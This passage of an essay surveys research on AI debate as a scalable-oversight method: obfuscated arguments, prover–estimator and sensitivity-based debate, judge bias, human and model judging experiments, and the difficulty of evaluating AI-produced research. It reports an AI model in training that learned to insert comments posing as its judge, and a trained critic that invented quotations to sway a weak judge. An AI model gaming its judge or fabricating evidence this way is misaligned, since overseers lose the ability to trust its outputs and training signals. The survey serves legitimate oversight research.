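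The judge also has to be right about the one step she checks, and sometimes she can be, even without the background. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow down to one inference. The inference is that the free functor from sets to groups is unique, because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and both forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. A reader who has never heard of functors can see that the conclusion follows from the premises. They still expected readers to feel uneasy, and asked whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

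One step in the case for MIRI's agenda is harder to judge, even though it is stated in simpler words. Suppose both debaters accept Soares's premise that a generally intelligent machine must reason about things it cannot fully compute, and also accept that nobody has a good theory of such reasoning. The critic attacks only the next step, that people therefore cannot make the machine safe.

The judge understands every word of the three short sentences she has to read. But to decide whether the step holds, she has to know how often engineers have made complicated things reliable without a theory of how they work, and whether advanced AI resembles those cases. The debaters could break the step down further, into claims about steam engines, medicines and neural networks, but someone would still have to weigh the comparisons, which takes the trained judgement she lacks. Irving and colleagues acknowledge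 that people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways nobody can formalise, and that questions requiring such reasoning are hard to debate.

In the theorem, the judge can also look up the facts of the question directly. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. The officer's question depends partly on forecasts, which nobody can check yet. She can learn from a debate that her decision depends on one of them, but not whether that forecast is right.

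Finally, the honest side must be able to find the error. Irving and colleagues expect debate to work only if the two sides are about equally strong, because a much stronger liar may tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. AI developers can match the sides by using two copies of the same system. A funder, however, may find nobody outside the claimant's circle who knows the agenda well enough to be the critic. Even two equally strong debaters may both know that an argument contains an error but be unable to find where it is.

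### Errors that neither side can locate

Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing debate with people arguing about physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they called an obfuscated argument.

Number theory provides a simple example. Fast tests can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and the proposer falsely claims that it is prime. The proposer divides the range where the smaller factor could be into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic runs the test and knows that one of the ten claims is false. To say which, it would have to find the factor, and a widely used form of encryption relies on how hard that is. If the critic guesses,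 the proposer divides the chosen interval into ten smaller ones.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would work on a judge, because the critic could explain that factoring is much harder than testing. They worried more about the physics arguments, which looked like honest arguments. To build one, a debater with a false answer picks a relevant-sounding sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and implies the answer, then supports the sub-claim in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has several false claims to build on, without knowing which claims are false.

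Honest arguments can be long too, so a judge cannot protect herself just by rejecting long ones. A dishonest critic can attack a sound argument of 1,000 steps by saying there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge hears the same exchange whichever side is lying. If only one step is wrong and she checks 100 at random, she has a 10% chance of finding it. In the physics debates, she often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable.

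Barnes and Christiano also explain why an expert cannot always give a shorter argument. Experts use concepts that make their reasoning compact, and they often trust those concepts because of experience. To convince a layperson, an expert has to replace these concepts with steps the layperson can check. The new argument may be so long, and so unlike the expert's own thinking, that the expert could not find a mistake in it either. Barnes and Christiano therefore think experts are justified in being 90% confident of many things they could not prove to a layperson in any reasonable time. MIRI may have had this difficulty in passing on its mathematical intuition. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, AI systems can have it too, because the version of an argument that people can judge may be too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own version is short.

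Barnes and Christiano had no solution. They concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was short enough to search for errors or robust enough to hold despite several of them.

### Prover–estimator debate

One way to avoid the problem is to stop dividing claims into sub-claims. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with moderate computing power, even against a liar with far more. The drawback is that the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form people can judge.

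*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to sub-claims but gives the critic an easier job. The proposer, now called the prover, divides its claim into sub-claims. The critic, now called the estimator, states how likely each is to be true, and how likely they are to be true or false together. The prover then chooses a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim, and at the end a human judgement replaces the estimate. The prover gains points when it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses them when it is wrong. It also gains points if the estimator's first estimate agrees with its answer.

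In the prime number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten sub-claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The main claim is then certainly false, although each sub-claim has a 90% chance of being true. The prover could gain a lot by pointing to the false sub-claim, but it can't identify it. Any sub-claim it picks is probably true, so the estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. The prover therefore gains little, and the estimator wins without finding the factor.

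Unfortunately, a dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a true claim. If the claim depends on ten true premises, the estimator can say that one of them must be false and that nobody knows which. Its estimates for the premises are only slightly wrong, but its estimate for the claim is completely wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be stable, which they define with a number ρ (the Greek letter rho):

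if each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong

In one example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Here ρ is 4, so a 1% error rate for single studies makes the conclusion wrong at most 4% of the time. For an argument that needs all ten of its premises, ρ is 10.

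In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover can provably win if it has a stable argument and knows whether its own sub-claims are true. An honest estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable. The method therefore rejects obfuscated arguments, but it also rejects sound arguments that nobody can put in a stable form.

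The estimator still has a lot of work to do because it must consider every combination of true and false sub-claims. For ten sub-claims, the bound on its work includes a factor of about a billion, so the prover can use only a few sub-claims at a time. The main theorem contained an error when Brown-Cohen and colleagues first posted it, because they had defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the mistake.

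### Random checks in place of estimates

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method. The proposer divides its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, the critic can win at once by showing this. Otherwise the critic picks a sub-claim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more to the conclusion, and the proposer defends it in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the sub-claim that is left.

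Suppose both sides agree to accept a claim if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. The proposer says that 66 do. If fewer than 50 actually do, the proposer must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66. One random check then has about a 26% chance of finding a wrong one, and ten checks have about a 95% chance. If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake could overturn the conclusion, and a random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it, so the critic objects that the argument is too sensitive.

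Li and colleagues show that sensitivity in this sense equals ρ. ρ is 1 divided by the chance that one well-chosen random check finds an error, in the worst case where the conclusion is false. The table lists ρ for several arguments.

| Argument | Fewest failures that overturn it | Sensitivity (ρ) | Chance that one check finds an error if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reasons, any one of which would be enough | 3 of 3 | 1 | 100% |
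| 66 of 99 papers, majority needed | 17 of 66 | about 4 | at least 26% |
| Ten premises, all needed | 1 of 10 | 10 | at least 10% |
| 50 of 99 papers, majority needed | 1 of 50 | 50 | at least 2% |

Dewey's reconstruction of the case for MIRI's agenda is like the third row, because every premise must hold. MIRI's own version, in which better theory would help with many kinds of failure at once, looks more like the second row. But if one mathematical intuition supports most of those reasons, they may all fail together, and checking them one at a time will not show how much support they give in combination. *automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate may not work on tasks without clear standards of success, because debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

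Errors become harder to find when sub-claims have sub-claims of their own. With d levels and a sensitivity of ρ at each, one debate has at least a 1 in ρ^d chance of catching a false claim. For five levels with a sensitivity of 4, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,100 debates are enough to be 95% sure of catching it. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion sub-claims at the lowest level if each claim has 99 parts. But each debate can end with a human judgement, and the officer cannot make 3,100 judgements in a day.

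The new method handles the same class of problems as prover–estimator debate, with stronger guarantees. It works on each individual question, while the older method works only on average. It also makes honesty each side's best strategy whatever the other side does, whereas in the older method the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's. The critic needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are false. A programme officer could work out much of that dependence herself and send the sub-claim she picks to a specialist.

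Li and colleagues also prove that no method can use much fewer human judgements for this kind of argument if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can question people but has no information about how they reach their answers. Every such method needs a number of judgements that grows in proportion to ρ to the power d. To do better, theorists would have to assume more about how people judge.

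A robust argument may not need a critic, which would help a funder who cannot find one. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that debaters will be equally able, or that one of them will be truthful. They show that a judge can question a single untrusted proposer if the final result would stay the same after a small share of the human answers changed. If the result would stay the same after changes to any 5% of the answers, she has to check on the order of 20 of them. The method requires a procedure with exact steps, agreed in advance. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge may have to check them all.

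### When the judge is wrong

All these methods end with a person judging a small question, and people can be systematically wrong about small questions. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. A debater may win because the judge already believes the debater's false premise, even if the opponent correctly identifies that premise.

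*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests a way to allow for such errors without knowing where they are. It assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small share of questions, say 1%. The critic may then overrule the judge on any 1% of questions it chooses. If the proposer can still win, its argument does not depend on the judge being right about any particular small set of questions.

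It is unclear which questions the 1% should refer to. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters might lead them to strange questions on which they are usually wrong. One could measure errors on the questions debaters raise, but nobody has shown that judges make few errors on those. A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions without known answers. Someone suggested in reply checking some answers with larger teams of experts, or raising the assumed error rate until the system can no longer do useful work and then lowering it slightly.

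The same reader raised a problem that would badly affect an obscure agenda. Questions about one narrow subject are a tiny share of all questions, so the critic could overrule every answer that matters to the dispute. For example, if the judge allowed for errors on 1% of all questions, nobody could win an argument about mathematical logic.

Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, as *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) states it, adding judges makes the vote more accurate if they judge independently and each is right more than half the time. If each judge has a 60% chance of being right, the majority vote is right about 75% of the time with 11 judges and about 98% with 101. But if the step looks wrong to people without the background and each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, the vote is right about 25%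 of the time with 11 judges and about 2% with 101.

Adding jurors helps little if they make the same mistakes, and the same is true of grant reviewers. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof that AI judges voting by majority can settle on wrong answers when their errors are highly correlated. In one test in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using five votes from a small language model instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. A funder would probably gain more from a second judge with a different background than from ten more judges like the first.

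A weak judge also does badly if the debaters must keep disagreeing. In the mathematical model in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), her verdict is then close to random. If the debaters are allowed to settle their differences, she can often accept the answer they agree on, but she then relies on them not making the same mistake.

Even a correct verdict can leave the judge with a slanted picture of other matters. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win in many ways, so it can choose which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them. In their model, a debater can shade each statement too slightly to affect the verdict, and the information this shading conveys about an unrelated question grows with the number of rounds. The officer could reach the right decision about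 an agenda in logic and still come away with too low an opinion of rival agendas, because the winning side took all its examples of failure from them.

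## What experiments show about judges who lack expertise

Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that only experiments could show where lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers have since tested debate on hundreds of people and many language models. People usually judge better after a debate than after hearing one side, but they still make many mistakes. Language models used as judges often gain nothing from the debate.

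### How researchers test debate

The experimenters choose questions whose answers they know and find judges who mostly don't know them. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer with no opponent. They normally make this adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right only half the time.

The advisers also have to know something the judge doesn't. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a set-up in which they have access to a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not seen. They can show her certified quotations, so she knows the words are in the story.

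In experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win. When the judge could see everything, debate brought small gains or none. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding the relevant passages rather than from better checking of the arguments.

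A programme officer can read the whole application. Her difficulty is in assessing it, so the weaker results were closer to her situation.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on subjects they knew little about, without hiding any text from them. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten developments such as mirror molecules, exascale computers and nuclear fusion. In a pair on American policy towards supersonic airliners in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable.

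Each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a whole debate ran to about 600 words.

The study analysed 507 human judgements across five experiments, but the main result comes from 92 people. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Another 80 people questioned a single adviser, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

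The two groups started at different levels, which makes their final scores hard to compare. It is more informative to see whose answers changed:

| | Right at first | Of these, switched to wrong | Wrong at first | Of these, switched to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 38 people | 4 (11%) | 54 people | 19 (35%) |
| Consultancy | 41 people | 18 (44%) | 39 people | 16 (41%) |

The single adviser changed right answers and wrong ones about equally often, while the debates mostly moved people toward the right answer. Yet people's average confidence rose more with the single adviser (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than after a debate (from 58 to 68). An officer who has spent an hour questioning an enthusiastic applicant should therefore be wary of her own growing confidence.

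A judge who is right 57.6% of the time still provides weak evidence. By the odds formula, her verdict multiplies the odds by 0.576 ÷ 0.424, or about 1.4. If one agenda in ten were good and she judged agendas this accurately, her approval would raise the chance that an agenda is good from 10% to about 13%.

Across the debate and group discussion experiments, people were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, but those who put their confidence at 75 or more were right 74% of the time. A funder could act only on confident verdicts, but would need another way to decide the remaining cases.

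Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who had read a debate could judge a related question better. Someone who had read about the American ban might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The 89 participants went from 50.6% accuracy on the debated question to 58.4% on the related one. Carro and colleagues take this to suggest that the benefit transfers, but the result was not statistically significant. The 95% interval for the final accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, so they may have been guessing. An officer who learns from a debate that one of the applicant's claims is false can't assume that she will judge the next claim any better.

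### What judges already believe

Carro and colleagues first asked everyone a broader question, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. After a debate, people who had answered it correctly went from 62% to 70% accuracy on the narrower question. Those who had answered it wrongly improved more, from 20% to 44%, but were still less accurate than random guessing (50%). Neither change was statistically significant on its own.

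Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied a subject on which people held firmer views. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, and could question the advisers, which were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, over 448 sessions of each.

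Most of the difference came from people with mainstream beliefs, who ended at 71% after a debate and 56% after a consultancy. Sceptics ended at 69% and 64%, a gap that could be due to chance.

The consultancy sessions also show that a single adviser can often talk a judge out of a correct answer. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge kept the right answer in only 49% of them. When the adviser was right and the judge was wrong, the judge switched 75% of the time. Judges switched more often when the adviser was right, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

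In both studies, the single adviser was wrong half the time by design. Real advisers may be right much more often, which would make simply believing them a serious alternative. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that a language model was right most of the time, but not always. Each person answered four hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and could cross-examine the model before giving a final answer. The model's first answers were right on three questions out of four.

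The model helped the participants improve from about 56% to 71%, but they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it, which made them less inclined to follow the model. They did better than the others on questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. In a second study, people searched the internet to check a model's answers and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones.

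So the value of an opponent depends on how often the adviser is wrong. If nine applications in ten are bad, an officer will be wrong that often if she believes every applicant, and arguments against the applicant could help her a great deal. If she is consulting a specialist who is nearly always right, a skilled opponent may do more harm than good.

### Juries

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. After the experiments, they grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 simulated juries of three and counted their separate answers as votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident people's votes got more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in the study.

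These results are close to the 65% that the Condorcet jury theorem gives for three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time.

The jurors' starting beliefs mattered much more than the voting rule. With weighted votes, groups reached the correct verdict 86% of the time when most members had the broader question right, but only 44% of the time when most had it wrong, even after the debate. A funder whose jurors all share a mistaken picture of the field should expect similarly poor verdicts.

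In another experiment, people discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes and then answered again. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

Panels of language models gained even less. In most of these tests, the panel consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each instructed to hold a true or a false general belief. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When panels of three had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, because judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer whether or not their own was right.

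Discussion did help panels of seven judges that mixed models from different companies, raising accuracy from 58% to 64%. Carro and colleagues had also given these judges different personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

### When a critic helps

Single language models were unpredictable judges too. With no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% accuracy after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite significant, and a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suspect that the stronger models already knew most of the facts, so debate could add little, and that the small ones could not evaluate the arguments.

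Elasky and colleagues looked for a more exact explanation. They had one model solve a programming problem or a logic puzzle and a second copy of that model act as critic. Unlike the opponent in an ordinary debate, the critic was free to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the first model defended its solution without a critic.

They scored the judges on macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns of the table show how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

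| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
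| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped on three of the five pairings, by about 7 to 16 points. On those three, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. On the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism as if it were testimony. The study cannot show how much the critic's advantage and the judge's checking each matter, because it had only five pairings and the two always occurred together or not at all.

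The critic mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, by pointing to something specific, such as an input on which the program would fail. Almost all of this benefit came from its first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the verdicts on the three successful pairings stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases. In the programming tasks, a second adviser who defended a solution was no substitute for a critic. A funder with little time could therefore pay one outside specialist to write a single critique instead of arranging a long exchange.

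A month later the team added mathematics problems and became more doubtful about the judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate beat consultancy in five of eight cases, but that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping" the critic. In the strongest Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made its mistakes on the hardest problems, which would explain part of the drop.

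Whether debate helped in mathematics also depends on the comparison. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution, without arguments. For this judge, debate only avoided the harm that one-sided advocacy did.

One reader who had worked on earlier experiments objected that this was not really adversarial debate and sounded more like a "scaffolded grader". The team agreed that its version is not adversarial. The tests therefore provide more evidence about expert criticism than about debates in which one side must defend a falsehood.

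If judges mostly adopt the critic's opinion, the funder's main task is to choose a good critic, so she again faces Goldman's problem of deciding which expert to believe. She can make this a little easier by asking for objections she can test. If she doesn't trust a critic, she can still use a counterexample that anyone can run, but not the critic's opinion that an agenda looks unpromising.

Very weak judges may need a different kind of help. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tested having two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest model judges, but stronger judges did about 3% to 4% worse with it than with debate. Mazur similarly suggested that the science court needed a referee more than judges.

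### Rhetoric

A debater can also win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. Some versions repeated early information to anchor the reader's view, some added an extra reason and more words, some contained logical fallacies, and some used professional-sounding jargon. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

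Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. On average, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual types of manipulation ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, with jargon at 7.2, but none was statistically significant by itself.

Liu and colleagues had screened the speeches on six language models. They kept a manipulated debate only if it changed at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and no model's verdict in the opposite direction. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already swayed at least one model, and jargon in an ordinary grant application may have less effect. But rewarding AI debaters for winning selects arguments in a similar way, so the figure may be realistic for systems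 trained on debate.

People were also right more often when the side telling the truth spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Speaking order may not explain the difference, because the order was fixed within each story. The comparison is therefore between two stories and two others, and the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

About 30% of the participants identified which side had used manipulation. They sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. Neither comparison proves that a warning or a checklist would help, because more careful readers may have spotted the manipulation and relied on physical evidence anyway. A funder could still ask her judges to write down which piece of evidence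 decided their verdict, which would at least reveal when there was none.

### Debate as a training method

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead observed what AI systems learn by themselves when rewarded for convincing a judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

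Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve competition math problems, with a weaker model judging the solutions without seeing the correct answers. When the model was trained alone, its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them.

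Kenton and colleagues then added a critic that received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. They consider the two-point gain less important than accuracy holding steady after the peak and the judge remaining reliable for much longer. This stability is valuable because people who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

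The critic exploited the judge as well. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the team imposed limits of 50 to 150 words. Even then it used bold type and capital letters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter account with the same title, compare the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence attorney. They don't mind if it lies, because only the first model's solution will be used after training. Lying matters more to a funder who wants to learn from the debate. The word limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error, which is a serious problem if the judge needs background to understand it.

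A second round of argument helped when the judge was weak. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge accepted them. Letting the first model reply undid much of the damage. This differs from Elasky and colleagues' finding about rebuttals, perhaps because their critics had not been trained to win and had less incentive to mislead. A funder should probably let an applicant answer a hostile critique, but may not need to if the critic has nothing to gain.

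In one of the smaller experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the correct answers available. The critic became good at classifying solutions as right or wrong when that was its only task, but it improved only slowly when it had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too erratic or too stubborn. Whatever the cause, the result resembles the problem of inferential distance, because a critic that had learned to recognise the truth still had great trouble getting a weaker judge to accept it.

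### How these tasks differ from judging an agenda

The questions in these experiments are short. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes on average, and a debate in Carro and colleagues' study fits on two pages. Daniel Dewey, by contrast, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda and still misunderstood parts of it. The experiments don't show whether a judge's advantage from debate would grow or disappear with an argument that takes that long to study.

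Each step also takes little background to check. The supersonic debate depends partly on whether Concorde carried passengers, which many readers can settle from memory. The detective stories contain all the evidence, and a computer can run a program on the input a critic proposes. The officer has no comparable way to check a critic's claim that a theory of ideal reasoning won't apply to neural networks.

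Finally, the experimenters know the correct answers, which allowed Elasky and colleagues to establish that their critics were better than their judges. They advise anyone who wants to use debate to check this first. A funder cannot do so for current research agendas, because nobody knows yet which of them are good. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that on tasks without clear answers, a more powerful AI judge's verdicts could be used in place of known answers. This would show whether a weaker judge agrees with a stronger one, but both might make the same mistakes.

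Researchers could design an experiment closer to the funder's problem by using old research programmes. Judges would read the case for and against a programme in a field they didn't know, as that case stood at the time, and decide whether to fund it. Historians would know how the work turned out, at least where somebody had funded it.

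## Research plans and findings produced by AI

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that leading AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers. Someone will have to judge these systems' proposals and reported findings. An evaluator can use most of the methods that apply to human researchers, but several of them are weaker when applied to AI.

### What changes when the claimant is an AI system

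The programme officer had a day to judge one application. An AI system could write a thousand in that time, so she would read only the few that some filter ranked highest. Those proposals would rank highest partly because they have merit and partly because the filter overrates them. Suppose each proposal's score is its merit plus a random error, both follow a bell curve, and the errors have twice the standard deviation of merit. Two reviewers' scores would correlate at 0.2 if their errors were independent and of this size, which is at the low end for grant reviewers.

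On average, the top-scoring proposal out of ten would look 3.4 standard deviations of merit better than a typical one but be only 0.7 better. The top-scoring proposal out of a thousand would look 7.2 standard deviations better but be only 1.4 better. The officer gets a better proposal from the larger pile but overrates it by about twice as much.

An AI system may also rely on background that nobody has. Another person could learn what the applicant in logic knows in six years, but an AI system may have picked up patterns from more data than anyone could read. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that an AI system's arguments may depend on concepts foreign to people. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could judge new work in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, even if they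 split up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. String theorists might be equally unable to judge the work of an AI system that became much better at string theory than they are.

Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output, such as by working through the claims in a string theory textbook, from judging the process behind it, such as by checking the authors' reputations. An evaluator who cannot judge the output can still judge the process, but this is harder when the research comes from an AI system. People usually have good evidence that a human colleague is at least trying to do good research, and they have less evidence that an AI system is. Endorsements from copies of the same model also help less, because ten copies are even less independent than a teacher and nine students.

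Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward convincing the raters instead of doing good research. A person might not notice when a plan just agrees with her favourite theory, though she would probably notice comments inserted in her own voice, as Google DeepMind's model learned to do.

### Persuasion

AI systems are already better than skilled people at changing minds through text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a person or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again.

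The best human persuaders in that experiment were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1). In a later experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

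The AI systems' persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. Their messages averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also could not tell who was misleading them. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

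These participants were members of the public discussing policy, and nobody has run the same test on research reviewers. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). The effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up, typically ten months later, but that is little help to an officer who must decide by evening.

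The evaluator could limit an AI to a short written case for its claims and refuse to chat with it. This would keep the AI from gaining an advantage by producing a lot of text, but it would also leave even less room to explain the background.

### Experiments, proofs and conceptual research

How much this matters depends on whether the evaluator can check the research by some means other than her own impression. Carlsmith divides research into three classes by how people check it. He thinks the second, "normal science", has a good record because of experiment and formal proof, which have separate rows in the table.

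| Class | How people check the work | Example from alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a clear measurement improves | Reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks |
| Normal science, by experiment | Run tests and compare the results with predictions | Showing that a model trained on insecure code misbehaves in other ways |
| Normal science, by formal methods | Check the mathematics or logic | Proving a theorem about an AI system's behaviour |
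| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Proposing debate before anyone could test it |

Conceptual research in this sense doesn't necessarily involve deeper thinking than other research. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith classifies it as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Research can also change category, as work on debate did once AI systems were good enough for experiments.

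Some mathematical research is still conceptual. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include an attempt to formalise reasoning under logical uncertainty, which was the subject of most of the work MIRI sent to Open Philanthropy. Somebody still has to judge whether the definitions capture what people meant by "good reasoning", just as somebody has to judge whether the definitions in a machine-checked proof capture what people meant.

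Philosophers, futurists and political thinkers still disagree about most of their big questions, so Carlsmith is much less confident that people can evaluate conceptual research. He proposes automating the checkable research first. Developers would then use huge amounts of it to learn which methods help people judge work they could not judge alone, and apply those methods to conceptual research.

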